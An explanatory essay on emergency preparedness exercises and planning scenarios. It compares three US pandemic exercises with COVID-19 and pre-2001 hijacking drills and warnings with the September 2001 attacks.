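# Preparedness exercises and the disasters they anticipated or missed

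## Preparedness exercises and the terms used to describe them

A preparedness exercise is a rehearsal in which the people who would respond to an emergency practise on an invented one. Governments, regulators and companies also keep national lists of risks, set the flood height that a power station must survive, calculate whether a bank could survive a recession, and estimate how much oil a runaway well might spill. All of these start from a scenario, a described course of events that a plan, exercise or test assumes. Planners have time and money to prepare for only a few of the countless ways things can go wrong, and the disaster that comes may not be one of those few. In that case, how useful is the preparation, and could anyone have identified the missing scenario beforehand?

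Even a long list of scenarios covers only a small share of possible disasters. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment, has 95 entries, including river flooding. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government summarises the river flooding scenario as a flood that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Real floods will differ in length and location. The Cabinet Office conceded in *About the National Risk Register*, its introduction to the 2023 edition, that no assessment will identify every possible risk. It therefore prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of an essential service, so that responders can use what they build for one emergency in another.

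### Kinds of exercise

The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) defines an exercise as any process by which an organisation trains its people, or has them practise so that it can assess and improve their work. This includes both a morning's discussion and a field rehearsal with many ambulances. Practitioners classify exercises by how much of the response participants actually carry out.

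In a discussion-based exercise, the participants only talk. The best-known form is the tabletop, in which a facilitator describes an emergency and the participants work out what they would do and whether their plans allow it. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), distinguishes basic tabletops, in which the scenario stays fixed, from more advanced ones, in which the facilitator hands out messages that change the situation during the discussion. The annexes to the UK Resilience Academy's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) include a sample script in which staff lose access to one computer system after another on the first working day after a bank holiday. By midday work has stopped, and overnight vandals make the office unusable. The players' tasks include finding a way to pay everyone's salary on the usual date.

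In a command-post exercise, decision-makers work from their real posts in real time, but the patients and ambulances are imaginary. Public Health England ran Exercise Cygnus in this format from 18 to 20 October 2016, with more than 950 participants from ministries, the health service, local emergency partnerships and six prisons. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) describes a scenario set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, with a vaccine on order but not yet available. Participants worked from their usual workplaces by email and telephone, and prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the British government's crisis committee. Two months earlier, the Department of Health had held a tabletop exercise, Exercise Cygnet, to prepare the health bodies. Organisers often start with a discussion like this before running an exercise that is closer to a real response.

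A live exercise sends out people and equipment but simulates the hazard. In one pictured in *Fire Engineering*'s *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, a smoke machine simulated ammonia leaking from a delivery truck, and the organisers used a different type of tank because they could not get the correct one. *Preparing Scotland Exercise Guidance* (2022), from Ready Scotland, the Scottish government's resilience service, compares exercise formats. Discussions are cheap and quick to organise but put nobody under pressure and reach only broad principles. Command-post exercises test decisions and the handling of information, without any operational staff. Live exercises test the whole operational plan, but they are expensive and disruptive and carry risks for participants.

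Exercise names vary between countries. What British planners call a simulation or command-post exercise is called a "functional" exercise in the United States and New Zealand, according to a comparison by OSRL, an oil spill response company.

After choosing a scenario, organisers must also decide how much of it to script. In what Ready Scotland calls a controlled exercise, they script every event in advance. This tests chosen parts of a plan thoroughly but may not reveal whether the plan can cope with a surprise. In free play, the participants' decisions determine what happens next. This easily produces surprises, but the participants may bypass whole areas of the plan, leaving them untested.

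### Risk registers, design limits and stress tests

In the remaining practices, which need no rehearsal, planners assume an event occurs and then work out its effects or what it would take to withstand it.

A national risk assessment ranks the emergencies that a government thinks it may face. The British assessment describes each one by its reasonable worst case, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after assessors exclude highly unlikely extremes. Assessors must use their judgement to decide which extremes to exclude. The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* acknowledges that there is no right answer and that even experts may disagree about the reasonable level.

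A nuclear plant's design basis is, for each kind of hazard, the most severe event that its regulator requires it to withstand. Suppose engineers use the records and geography of a coastal site to set the design-basis flood at six metres. They then build walls to that height, or put the pumps, switchboards and emergency generators above it. A flood of seven metres is "beyond design basis". The plant may survive it because of spare margin or luck, but the walls and the siting of the equipment give no assurance that it will.

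A bank stress test is a calculation of whether a bank would stay solvent under a prescribed adverse scenario. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs its losses. Supervisors might prescribe a recession in which unemployment doubles and house prices fall by a quarter. Take a bank with assets of 100 and capital of 12. If it would earn 3 during that recession and lose 9 on bad loans, it ends with

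12 + 3 − 9 = 6.

If the required minimum is 4.5, the bank passes, but with losses of 11 it would end with 4 and fail. The result depends on how the losses are estimated from the scenario, and on whether the scenario includes the kind of trouble that would actually hurt this bank. British emergency planners use the term "stress test" for something else. The UK Resilience Academy uses it to mean a discussion exercise with deliberately adversarial questioning.

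A worst-case discharge is the largest oil spill that an offshore operator in the United States must calculate and plan for. For an exploration well, the operator estimates how much oil would escape each day if the well blew out and nobody could shut it. If the estimate is 50,000 barrels a day, the operator must show which vessels, floating barriers and skimmers (machines that lift oil off the water) it would deploy for a spill of that size. The scenario is little more than a number, but it determines how much equipment must be kept ready.

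### What each practice is for

The Cabinet Office tells organisers to answer the question "what is the exercise for?" first, and only then to write a scenario that fits the answer. It gives the example of an air crash. An exercise to prepare one airport for an accident on its own runway has to get the details of the place right, but an exercise to practise an organisation's crisis procedures can use any believable crash.

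The purpose of an exercise also determines what counts as failure. A coastal town might rehearse for a flood and then have a fire at a chemical works. If the rehearsal was meant to train the control room, and staff share information better during the fire because of it, the exercise succeeded even though it rehearsed a different hazard. If it was meant to test the flood plan, the fire provides little evidence of whether it succeeded. If the town also used its flood scenario to set the height of a sea wall, and water later rises a metre above the wall, the scenario has failed, however well everybody rehearsed.

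In its guidance on business continuity, the UK government lists training, testing and validation among the main purposes of exercises. Validation here means confirming existing arrangements and finding ways to improve them. An exercise that tests a plan is most useful when it reveals faults, and the Cabinet Office warns that one which "demonstrates a perfect plan" was probably a wasted opportunity. An exercise should count as a failure if it misses a fault it could have exposed, or if nobody repairs a fault that the organisers recorded.

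Exercises can also serve to persuade. FEMA includes "changes in perceptions" among the aims of a tabletop. When organisers want a minister or a chief executive to take a danger seriously, the exercise's success depends on whether money and attention follow rather than on the scenario's accuracy, so it can succeed even if most of the details are wrong.

When the purpose is to size equipment, the magnitude of the assumed event is almost all that matters. A design basis fails when the real event exceeds it. A discharge plan can fail in the same way, or because the equipment cannot handle even the spill that the operator correctly foresaw. A stress test is used to set bank capital, so it fails most clearly when a bank passes and then collapses. The collapse points to a bad model if the bank faced the prescribed recession and proved weaker than calculated, and to a bad choice of scenario if it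 faced a kind of trouble that the supervisors had never prescribed. In all these cases, assuming a worse event is not a complete answer, because walls, vessels and idle capital are expensive.

Large exercises tend to mix several purposes. That leaves plenty of room for argument afterwards about whether one of them worked.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, or how probable something is, and events can count against it. A scenario is an assumption that something happens, made to examine whether we could cope with it. Events can show that the assumption was a poor choice, but not that it was false.

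The Cabinet Office says the scenarios in Britain's national register "are not a prediction of what is most likely to happen", and it makes the same point about exercises. Assessors describe a reasonable worst case and separately estimate its likelihood, using five bands that run from below 0.2% to above 25%. The estimates cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts because, the UK government explains, malicious threats change faster.

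The public has sometimes mistaken planning figures for predictions. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review for the four governments of the UK, reported that this happened as soon as the government published figures for how many people might fall ill and die in the 2009 swine flu pandemic. England's chief medical officer had carefully explained at his press briefings that these were worst-case estimates for planning, but the impression still spread that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. By 18 March 2010, 457 people were known to have died.

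Hine put part of the blame on the phrase itself, since "reasonable worst case" suggests an outcome that is fairly likely when the opposite is usually true. The other part lay in how the modellers had built the scenario. They had set each parameter at its own reasonable worst value and then combined them. Suppose that there are three: the share of people who fall ill, the share of the ill who develop complications, and the share of those who die. Give each a one-in-ten chance of reaching its assumed value. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them do so together is

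1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

Some of Hine's interviewees objected that such a scenario becomes extremely unlikely. How far they were right depends on how independent the parameters are. If whatever raises one parameter also raises the others, the joint probability could be much closer to one in ten.

People in government, as well as newspaper readers, had begun to treat an assumption as a forecast. Several contributors told Hine that it had been difficult to move from a plan built around a worse pandemic to a response in proportion to the one that had arrived. Hine wanted ministers to choose consciously, early on, between providing for the worst case and acting on the most likely outcome while watching for signs that it was wrong. She also recommended that the health departments reconsider the phrase, but they kept it. The Department of Health added a warning to the *UK Influenza Pandemic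 Preparedness Strategy 2011* that planning assumptions are not a prediction, and it attributed the misunderstanding to its own failure to say how unlikely anything worse would be. The phrase still appears in the 2026 register.

The official wording is accurate, but choosing a scenario still involves some forecasting. Assessors who exclude "highly unlikely" extremes have judged the probability of everything they exclude, as has an engineer who considers nothing above six metres. That judgement can be wrong. When a disaster falls outside the scenario, planners can defend what they included by saying "it was never a prediction", but this does not justify what they left out.

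### The cases

The attacks of 11 September 2001 raise the question of whether American officials had imagined hijacked airliners being used as weapons. Before COVID-19, Britain had used one influenza scenario to represent pandemics in general. The tsunami of March 2011 tested the design basis of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The 1999 flood at Blayais, a French nuclear plant, is relevant to how regulators revise design limits. The spill from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico can be compared with the worst case in an operator's plan. Several banks passed a stress test and later failed. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence now draw up their own scenario lists, with a much shorter record of disasters to check them against.

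## What it takes for an exercise to have anticipated a disaster

Three large pandemic exercises took place in the United States in the twenty months before COVID-19 appeared. One featured a coronavirus, another an influenza virus, and the third a virus that extremists had built in a laboratory. Whether any of them anticipated COVID-19 depends on what "anticipated" means. The word covers several achievements, and an exercise can manage some of them without the others. Five questions make the judgement easier.

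1. Hazard: did the organisers rehearse the kind of event that later came?
2. Mechanism: did the harm in the scenario arise and spread as it later did?
3. Scale: were the casualties, the area and the duration comparable?
4. Capabilities: did participants have to do what responders later had to do, in similar quantities and with a real chance of failing?
5. Action: before the disaster, did anyone change anything because of what the exercise had shown?

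This grading was made for this comparison. It is not an established scale, and the organisers of the exercises did not use it.

The answer to the first question depends on how finely one describes the hazard. All three exercises rehearsed a new respiratory virus, but only one rehearsed a new coronavirus. A workable rule is to distinguish between hazards only where they require different preparations. Hospitals need the same masks for influenza and coronaviruses, so the broad description is good enough for planning mask supplies. It is too broad for planning drug stockpiles, because influenza drugs don't help against a coronavirus.

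The fourth question mentions failure because organisers can assume that a problem has already been solved. If they announce that a laboratory test exists, participants won't find out how hard it is to make one. Organisers mostly can't control whether anyone acts on an exercise, so one that nobody acts on may still have been good.

### Three American exercises

Clade X was a day-long tabletop exercise held in Washington on 15 May 2018. According to *Clade X*, the organisers' account from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, ten prominent people played US government leaders at meetings of the National Security Council. Julie Gerberding, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, played the CDC director. In the scenario, a fringe group wanting to reduce the human population had modified a parainfluenza virus, which normally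 causes ordinary respiratory infections, by inserting genes from the far deadlier Nipah virus.

In the Clade X exercise, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018) showed players slides with 8.7 million known cases and 3.1 million deaths worldwide after five months. The center's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) puts the final toll at 150 million deaths within a year, including 15 million Americans, although Business Insider reported that those deaths took 20 simulated months. Early in the scenario, about a tenth of infected people die. At that rate, 150 million deaths would require 1.5 billion infections, or fewer if the death rate rose as hospitals failed. The organisers concluded that the United States should learn to produce new vaccines within months, strengthen its public health system and plan how to use all of its hospitals in a catastrophe.

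The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. After two tabletop exercises and a seminar, more than 35 operations centres took part in a four-day exercise in August. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, and 87 hospitals among the participants. In the scenario, tourists catch a new H7N9 bird flu in China and carry it home. The August exercise began 47 days after doctors identify the first American case, in Chicago. Players received forecasts of 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States, but the four days covered only the early growth of the epidemic.

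HHS was supposed to lead the federal response, but it found that it could neither assign tasks to other departments nor pay them for their help. It would have needed more than $10 billion immediately, and money from an emergency request to Congress can take over two months to become available. American factories could not make enough protective equipment, needles or syringes, and HHS expected other countries to keep their own supplies.

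Event 201 was a three-and-a-half-hour pandemic exercise held in a New York hotel on 18 October 2019. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security hosted it with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. According to the center's *Event 201*, the 15 players came from business, government and public health, and included George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention. In the scenario, a coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to people in Brazil and kills 65 million people in 18 months. *CAPS* (Adalja and Warmbrod, 2019), the exercise's fact sheet on the invented disease, set the fatality rate at 7%, which implies about 930 million cases. The organisers published seven recommendations, which included larger international stockpiles, more capacity to make vaccines, drugs and tests, continued travel and trade, and better methods against misinformation.

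The three exercises compare with COVID-19 roughly as follows.

| | Clade X | Crimson Contagion | Event 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | New respiratory virus, but an engineered one | New respiratory virus, but influenza | New coronavirus |
| Mechanism | Travellers and mild cases spread it, after a deliberate release | Travellers spread it from China | Travellers and mild cases spread it |
| Scale | Far too deadly | Within about a factor of two for American deaths | Several times too deadly |
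| Capabilities | Senior players discussed them | Agencies, states and hospitals tried them out | Senior players discussed them |
| Action | Little before 2020 | Little before 2020 | Little before 2020 |

### What the organisers foresaw

Crimson Contagion came closest on scale. HHS's scenario had 586,000 American deaths, and the official American toll from COVID-19 passed one million in 2022. The official worldwide count reached about seven million, and estimates that include unreported deaths are at least twice as high, but the 65 million deaths in Johns Hopkins's Event 201 were still several times too many. Event 201 was also too pessimistic about vaccines. Its scenario ruled out a vaccine in the first year, whereas British regulators authorised one for COVID-19 in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome.

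Apart from the terrorists, the Clade X slides were largely accurate about how a pandemic would unfold. At the first meeting, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told players that airport screening might miss people who had mild symptoms or were still incubating the disease. The fictional president then suspended travel from Germany and Venezuela for four weeks, but suspected cases still reached the United States. By September in the scenario, schools had closed, the CDC was encouraging people to work from home, and the public was searching for masks.

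The best comparison of exercises with real events is Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump*, published in August 2020, years before the pandemic ended. It says that exercises over the previous two decades anticipated leaky travel bans, shortages of medical equipment, misinformation and a scramble for vaccines. In the third week of January 2020, the American government's only public step was to screen travellers from China for symptoms at a handful of airports.

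Conflict between Washington and the states appeared in both exercises about American government. The Clade X players had to advise whether the president should take over a quarantine in Massachusetts, and later what to do about hospitals that refused to accept infected patients. In Crimson Contagion the conflict arose during play, when one state asked for its full allocation of ventilators from the national stockpile, believing it already owned them. HHS refused because it had assessed the state's needs differently, and the state had no plan for a refusal. States also closed schools at different times, which confused participants, and several found closures harder than they had expected. Officials in Chicago estimated that closing schools would cost the city about $40 million a week, and some children would lose their only hot meals.

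### Testing and the White House

Four weeks after the first patient falls ill in Clade X, the CDC already has a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material. One line on a slide presents the test as something the players can rely on.

Laboratory testing for COVID-19 went wrong in the United States in February 2020. According to Scientific American, the CDC began shipping test kits to public health departments on 6 February, and three days later laboratories were reporting that the kits did not work. Scientists in several states had been checking alternative tests since late January, but the Food and Drug Administration, which authorises tests, was not ready to allow their use. Some laboratories received permission on 29 February, but by then the virus had been spreading undetected. Kelly Wroblewski of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, who took part in the 2019 exercise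 Crimson Contagion, told the magazine that simulations often overlooked laboratory testing.

The organisers had given some thought to testing. HHS named diagnostics among the goods that would run short, and Event 201's recommendations called for more capacity to manufacture them. Think Global Health lists diagnostics among the needs stressed "time and again" in two decades of preparedness work. But planners had mostly considered the risk that a country would not buy enough tests. In February, one agency made a faulty test while another delayed the replacements, and nothing like that appears in the organisers' accounts of the three exercises. A planner who had followed their advice and set aside more money for tests would still have lost most of February.

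The other large omission from pandemic simulations was a White House that sidelined its own public health agency. The simulations regularly featured confusion among officials, but none explored this scenario, according to Scientific American. In March 2020 the CDC stopped giving press briefings while the Trump administration reassured the public that the virus was less serious than health experts said. In an editorial that July, four former CDC directors wrote that the administration had silenced the agency and revised its guidelines.

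In Crimson Contagion, by contrast, HHS recorded the CDC's communication with the public and with responders as a success. HHS recommended that future exercises examine "the political aspects involved in managing pandemics", but this was the last item in a list of recommendations about school closures. In Clade X, players advised an offstage president, and the organisers announced his decisions at the next meeting.

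The format probably explains part of the gap, because players whose job is to advise a leader have little to do if he ignores them. It would also have been awkward for a government department to write a scenario in which its own president refused to listen.

### The right virus and the right weaknesses

Event 201 and Crimson Contagion took place two months apart and succeeded at nearly opposite things. Event 201 used a virus from the right family two months before China reported a mysterious pneumonia in Wuhan, but it could not have revealed a fault in how states ask Washington for ventilators, because its participants weren't requesting any. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security designed it to educate senior leaders, and the center itself distinguishes this from testing an organisation's procedures.

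Crimson Contagion simulated the wrong virus but was much more accurate about how American government worked. States had no standard form for requesting supplies, so they wrote their requests as essays. Federal agencies often failed to acknowledge the requests, so states sent them again, and the duplicates caused further delays. HHS and FEMA used separate computer systems, so staff had to copy messages by hand from one to the other. Both agencies sent the National Security Council briefings with partly different information, and senior officials could not tell which agency's was authoritative. Participants never established whether the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry in the interest of national defence, would allow them to order medical supplies. All of these problems would arise with any dangerous respiratory virus.

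The choice of influenza made the exercise easier in one respect. HHS had a stockpile of H7N9 vaccine that was poorly matched to the new strain but could serve as a first dose, and existing antiviral drugs could treat the virus. At one point in the exercise, the CDC declined to recommend releasing more antivirals to the states because the market had enough. Responders in early 2020 had no vaccine and no proven antiviral, so some of the supplies that participants practised distributing in August 2019 were ones they would not have.

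Which exercise anticipated more depends on what it is used for. A company deciding which virus families to develop vaccines against would have learned more from Event 201, while an official deciding what to fix before winter would have learned far more from Crimson Contagion. For emergency planning in general, the official's question seems more important, because masks and a clear chain of command are useful in any respiratory pandemic, while knowing the name of the virus does little for a government that cannot buy masks. A match on the virus alone is also weaker evidence of foresight, because with enough exercises one may match by luck.

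The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), published on 24 January, responded to questions about whether Event 201 had predicted the outbreak. It said that the organisers had made no prediction and were not now forecasting 65 million deaths, and that the figures used for the exercise's fictional virus did not resemble those of the new one.

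The reply is correct about the virus and the death toll. But in the same statement, the organisers said the exercise highlighted challenges that "would likely arise in a very severe pandemic", which is a forecast conditional on a pandemic coming. Most of those challenges did arise, so the organisers deserve some credit for foreseeing them, though they seem to disclaim it. Their advice has a more mixed record. They wanted countries to keep travel going even in a severe pandemic, but New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020 and was among the places that contained the virus.

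### What became of the findings

The weaknesses that Crimson Contagion exposed were written down before anyone had heard of COVID-19. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October, and the final version followed in January 2020. HuffPost, relaying an investigation by the *New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. Nobody could have rebuilt domestic mask manufacturing between October and January, but it should have been possible to design a request form or settle which department was in charge.

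Think Global Health argues that Crimson Contagion exposed a failure going back twenty years, through several administrations and repeated warnings. If that is right, the exercise mostly confirmed old weaknesses, and its late date does little to excuse the government as a whole.

Those who did respond to exercises may also have chosen the easier lessons. Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global development, a Washington think tank, told Scientific American that biosecurity specialists often concentrated on vaccines and neglected the "middle game", the months when a country has failed to contain an outbreak, has no vaccine yet, and needs many health workers to test people, trace their contacts and quarantine them. The magazine found the same emphasis in the discussions that followed Clade X and Crimson Contagion.

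Exercises have sometimes prompted governments to act. Soon after Dark Winter, a 2001 simulation of a smallpox attack, the United States committed to a national supply of smallpox vaccine. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins centre and helped lead that exercise, has an interest in crediting it, but he says that fresh memories of the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001 also encouraged Congress to act, along with Dark Winter and a later exercise.

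Taiwan is a similar case. After more than 70 people there died of SARS in 2003, the government reorganised its emergency response and then held outbreak exercises every year. By August 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from COVID-19. It is hard to say how much of this low death toll was due to the exercises and how much to the memory of SARS, which had made people willing to take part in them. Stephen Morrison of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who described the Taiwanese exercises to the magazine, doubted whether simulations could persuade policymakers without the experience of a real epidemic.

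### The index that ranked the United States first

While the exercises were finding faults in American preparedness, the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which the Johns Hopkins centre helped to produce, ranked the United States first. The index graded 195 countries on their readiness for outbreaks, using more than 100 factors. On 27 February 2020, while the faulty test kits were still holding up American laboratories, President Trump displayed the report at a White House briefing and said, "We're rated number one." By early August the United States had more than 150,000 deaths, while Vietnam, which had ranked well below it, had responded quickly and coherently.

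Ranking first is weak evidence that a country is ready. Think Global Health points out that the index found preparedness inadequate around the world, so the United States ranked first among countries that were generally underprepared. Beth Cameron of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, another of the organisations behind the index, also defended it, telling Scientific American that the country had the right tools but was not choosing to use them.

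Her distinction is reasonable, but in drawing it she concedes that a count of tools is a poor guide to what a government will do. It also fits the failure of testing better than it might seem to. The index praised American laboratory networks and "an extensive commercial market" for diagnostic tests. The laboratories existed, but for most of February federal rules kept them from using the tests they had developed. An assessor who counts laboratories will not notice such a rule until somebody tries to work under it. A functional exercise could have revealed it if the organisers had made participants obtain a test instead of giving them one.

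One bad result for the top-ranked country is not enough to discredit an index of 195 countries. A fair test would compare scores with outcomes in all of them, and adjust for age, since COVID-19 killed mainly old people, and for unrecorded deaths. Rich countries tend to have high scores, old populations and thorough death records, so a simple comparison of scores with reported deaths could make preparedness look useless, or even harmful, when it had saved lives.

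## Imagination and the September 2001 attacks

On 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners that had taken off from Boston, Newark and Washington. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US Defense Department. The fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania as its passengers tried to retake it. Nearly 3,000 people died.

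Before COVID-19, American officials had at least thought of a pandemic. After September 2001, many said that nobody could have thought of such an attack, and "failure of imagination" became a common explanation of the disaster. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody in government conceived of terrorists using airliners as weapons.
2. If somebody had, the government would have changed its defences.
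3. So what the government lacked was imagination.

People in several agencies had conceived of attacks like those of September 2001, but the defences barely changed. This suggests that a lack of inventive scenario writers was not the main problem.

### What officials had imagined

The idea of crashing a plane into a building was decades old by 2001. According to the endnotes to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, Samuel Byck tried to seize an aircraft at Baltimore's airport in 1974 and make the pilots crash it into the White House. In August 1998 American intelligence received a report that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. An official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated aviation security, thought this improbable because Libyan aircraft lacked the range, apparently assuming that the attackers would fly a plane from Libya rather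 than hijack one elsewhere.

Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House, had worried about the danger from aircraft since the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. The 9/11 Commission's chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight* describes a paper exercise he chaired in 1998 to expose the weakness of Washington's air defences. In the scenario, terrorists seize a Learjet on the ground in Atlanta, load it with explosives and fly it towards a target in Washington. Clarke asked officials from the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service what they could do. The Pentagon officials said they could send fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, but they would need the president's permission to shoot, and there was no mechanism for requesting it. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

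In August 1999 the FAA's security intelligence office listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among a few ways Osama bin Laden might hijack an aircraft. Its analysts considered this unlikely, "an option of last resort", because it would leave no chance to negotiate. They expected bin Laden to want hostages he could exchange for prisoners, above all the cleric Omar Abdel Rahman. They had some grounds for this expectation, since the president's daily intelligence briefing had described such a hostage plan eight months earlier. In March 2000 a Justice Department lawyer, apparently on his own initiative, wrote 34 pages on the law of shooting down aircraft, warning that a fuelled Boeing 747 could destroy virtually any building in the world.

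The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, had also rehearsed for attacks by airliner. In April 2004 President George W. Bush said that nobody in his government could "envision flying airplanes into buildings on such a massive scale". The Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky responded in *Bush Administration's Misstatement of the Day* (2004) by reprinting a *USA Today* report on NORAD's drills in the two years before the 2001 attacks. In some drills, simulated hijackers used airliners as weapons, and one simulated target was the World Trade Center. In another, fighters practised shooting down a jet over the Atlantic that supposedly carried chemical poisons. NORAD confirmed that it had held hijacking exercises but said they were regional drills, not its regular continent-wide ones.

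A White House spokesman told the newspaper that the administration had not known about the drills. If that is true, Bush may have described his own circle accurately, but he was wrong about the government. At least one drill was already public. General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, had acknowledged it in October 2001, when the Associated Press' *NORAD Trained for Hijacking Event Before Terrorist Attacks* (2001) reported that a hijacked plane in the drill had hit a prominent American target.

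Some versions of the claim that officials failed to imagine the attacks are still defensible. After an airliner exploded near New York in 1996, a commission under Vice President Al Gore consulted experts inside and outside government about aviation security, but its report did not mention suicide hijackings. Officials also underestimated how many people could die. A week before the attacks, even Clarke wrote of only "hundreds" of Americans killed when he asked the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, to imagine the day after an al-Qaeda attack.

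Eberhart told *USA Today* that the events of 11 September "were never anticipated or exercised". His statement is consistent with the drills if he meant the whole combination of several airliners hijacked inside the United States on one morning by men who could fly them. Clarke had imagined a suicide flight from an American airport, NORAD had imagined an airliner hitting a skyscraper, and the Justice Department's lawyer had imagined the destructive power of a fuelled jet, but nobody is known to have put these ideas together.

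### What the drills assumed

NORAD's planners mostly assumed that a hijacked aircraft would come from abroad, and they expected this to give them time to identify it and send up fighters, according to the 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*. NORAD's formal mission covered threats from inside North America as well as outside, but the command had come to define its job as defence against external attack. Miles wrote in *NORAD monitors U.S. sky to protect homeland*, an article for the military's press service, that an attack from within the country's borders had seemed "almost inconceivable" to NORAD.

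Eberhart told the Associated Press that NORAD had not practised for domestic hijackings because they were rare and because it trusted airport security to prevent them. That trust was poorly founded, because the Gore commission had already pointed out lax screening of passengers and their hand luggage.

The assumption also affected what radar operators looked at. Miles Kara, who worked on the Commission's staff, later studied audio recordings from the NORAD sector for the north-eastern United States. His *9-11: Exercise Vigilant Guardian 01* explains that operators routinely dropped aircraft over land from their screens. An airliner that had taken off in the continental United States counted as "friendly, by definition" as long as its transponder, the device that transmits an aircraft's identity and altitude, was working. On 11 September the hijackers switched off the transponders on three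 of the four aircraft.

NORAD's annual exercise, Vigilant Guardian, was in progress in September 2001. In one of its scenarios, Cuban asylum seekers hijacked an aircraft and asked to fly to New York. In another, terrorists aboard an aircraft threatened to blow it up over the city, but they did not take control of it, and the pilot did not know they were there. The sector's crews also practised interceptions, which Kara found they consistently did well as long as someone gave them a defined target.

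The difference in warning time was large. The sector heard about the first hijacking at 8:38, nine minutes before the aircraft hit the north tower. The nearest fighters on alert were 153 miles from New York. After receiving the order, they took about seven minutes to get into the air. At 600 miles an hour, roughly the speed that NORAD used in its own calculations, the flight would have taken another 15 minutes:

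7 + 15 = 22 minutes.

The military had even less warning of the other three hijackings. At the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), Eberhart testified that NORAD could have shot the airliners down if the FAA had passed on the news as soon as it knew. NORAD would have had very little time to stop the first one, because an air traffic controller recognised the hijacking at about 8:25, 22 minutes before the impact. Somebody would also have had to order the killing of the 92 people on board when no hijacker had yet flown an airliner into anything.

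The hijackings in NORAD's exercises were often only nominal. Major General Craig McKinley told the Commission that planners left threats to crash an aircraft "to the scriptwriters", who used them to broaden the response required of participants. A crash threat could therefore appear in a script even if nobody had decided that NORAD needed a defence against it. Kara's *9-11: Training, Exercises, and War Games* (2009) describes the typical hijacking in these exercises as "notional, a paper exercise", and concludes that the exercises prepared neither NORAD nor the government for the threat they faced. Kara was defending an inquiry he had worked on, but his judgement fits what NORAD said about the drills.

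The one clear exception to the assumption about foreign flights was an exercise NORAD was planning in July 2001, in which two aircraft would be hijacked after leaving airports in Utah and Washington State. NORAD held the exercise, Amalgam Virgo 02, in June 2002. Gilmore (2002) reports in *NORAD-Sponsored Exercise Prepares For Worst-Case Scenarios* that about 1,500 people took part, including FBI, FAA and Delta Airlines staff. The aircraft carried military personnel posing as civilians, and about a dozen fighters responded.

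Two months before the attacks, somebody at NORAD could imagine two simultaneous hijackings inside the United States. But the aircraft were bound for Alaska and western Canada, and fighters escorted them to airfields there. A spokesman hinted that the pilots had also simulated shooting them down, according to the Associated Press' *Hijacking drill tests US response* (2002). He also said the September attacks had helped officials refine the exercise, so the shootdown may have been a later addition.

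### The rejected Pentagon scenario

In April 2001 staff working for the Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior military officers, were preparing an exercise called Positive Force. It was meant to test whether national military leaders could carry on in a crisis if the Pentagon's operations centres were out of action. CBS News' *Military Mulled Terror Plane Drill* reports that NORAD officers proposed a background scenario in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon. The planners rejected this and several other proposals.

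The Commission found that the planners rejected the scenario because they thought it was too unrealistic and would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs at the time of the hearing, mentioned only the distraction in his testimony. An email from a former NORAD officer, which a watchdog group released in 2004, said only that the scenario was considered too unrealistic.

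If participants were supposed to be fighting a war in Korea, a terrorist attack on Washington could reasonably have seemed a distraction. Lack of realism was a weaker objection, because how the Pentagon is put out of action hardly matters in an exercise about carrying on without it.

Planners have to discard some scenarios as unrealistic, and in this case they judged plausibility by precedent and current intelligence. Myers testified that he knew of no case, apart from Japan's suicide pilots in the Second World War, in which anyone had used an aircraft as a weapon. He added that most of the intelligence before September 2001 pointed to ordinary hijackings.

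Whether there was a precedent depends on how broadly one describes the attack. Nobody had flown a hijacked airliner into a building, but terrorists had driven truck bombs into buildings, and in October 2000 al-Qaeda used a boat to attack the USS *Cole*, an American warship. The 9/11 Commission thought the step from these vehicles to aircraft was "not far-fetched". Planners who reject any scenario without a close precedent will exclude every new method of attack, and terrorists have good reason to look for methods that their targets do not expect.

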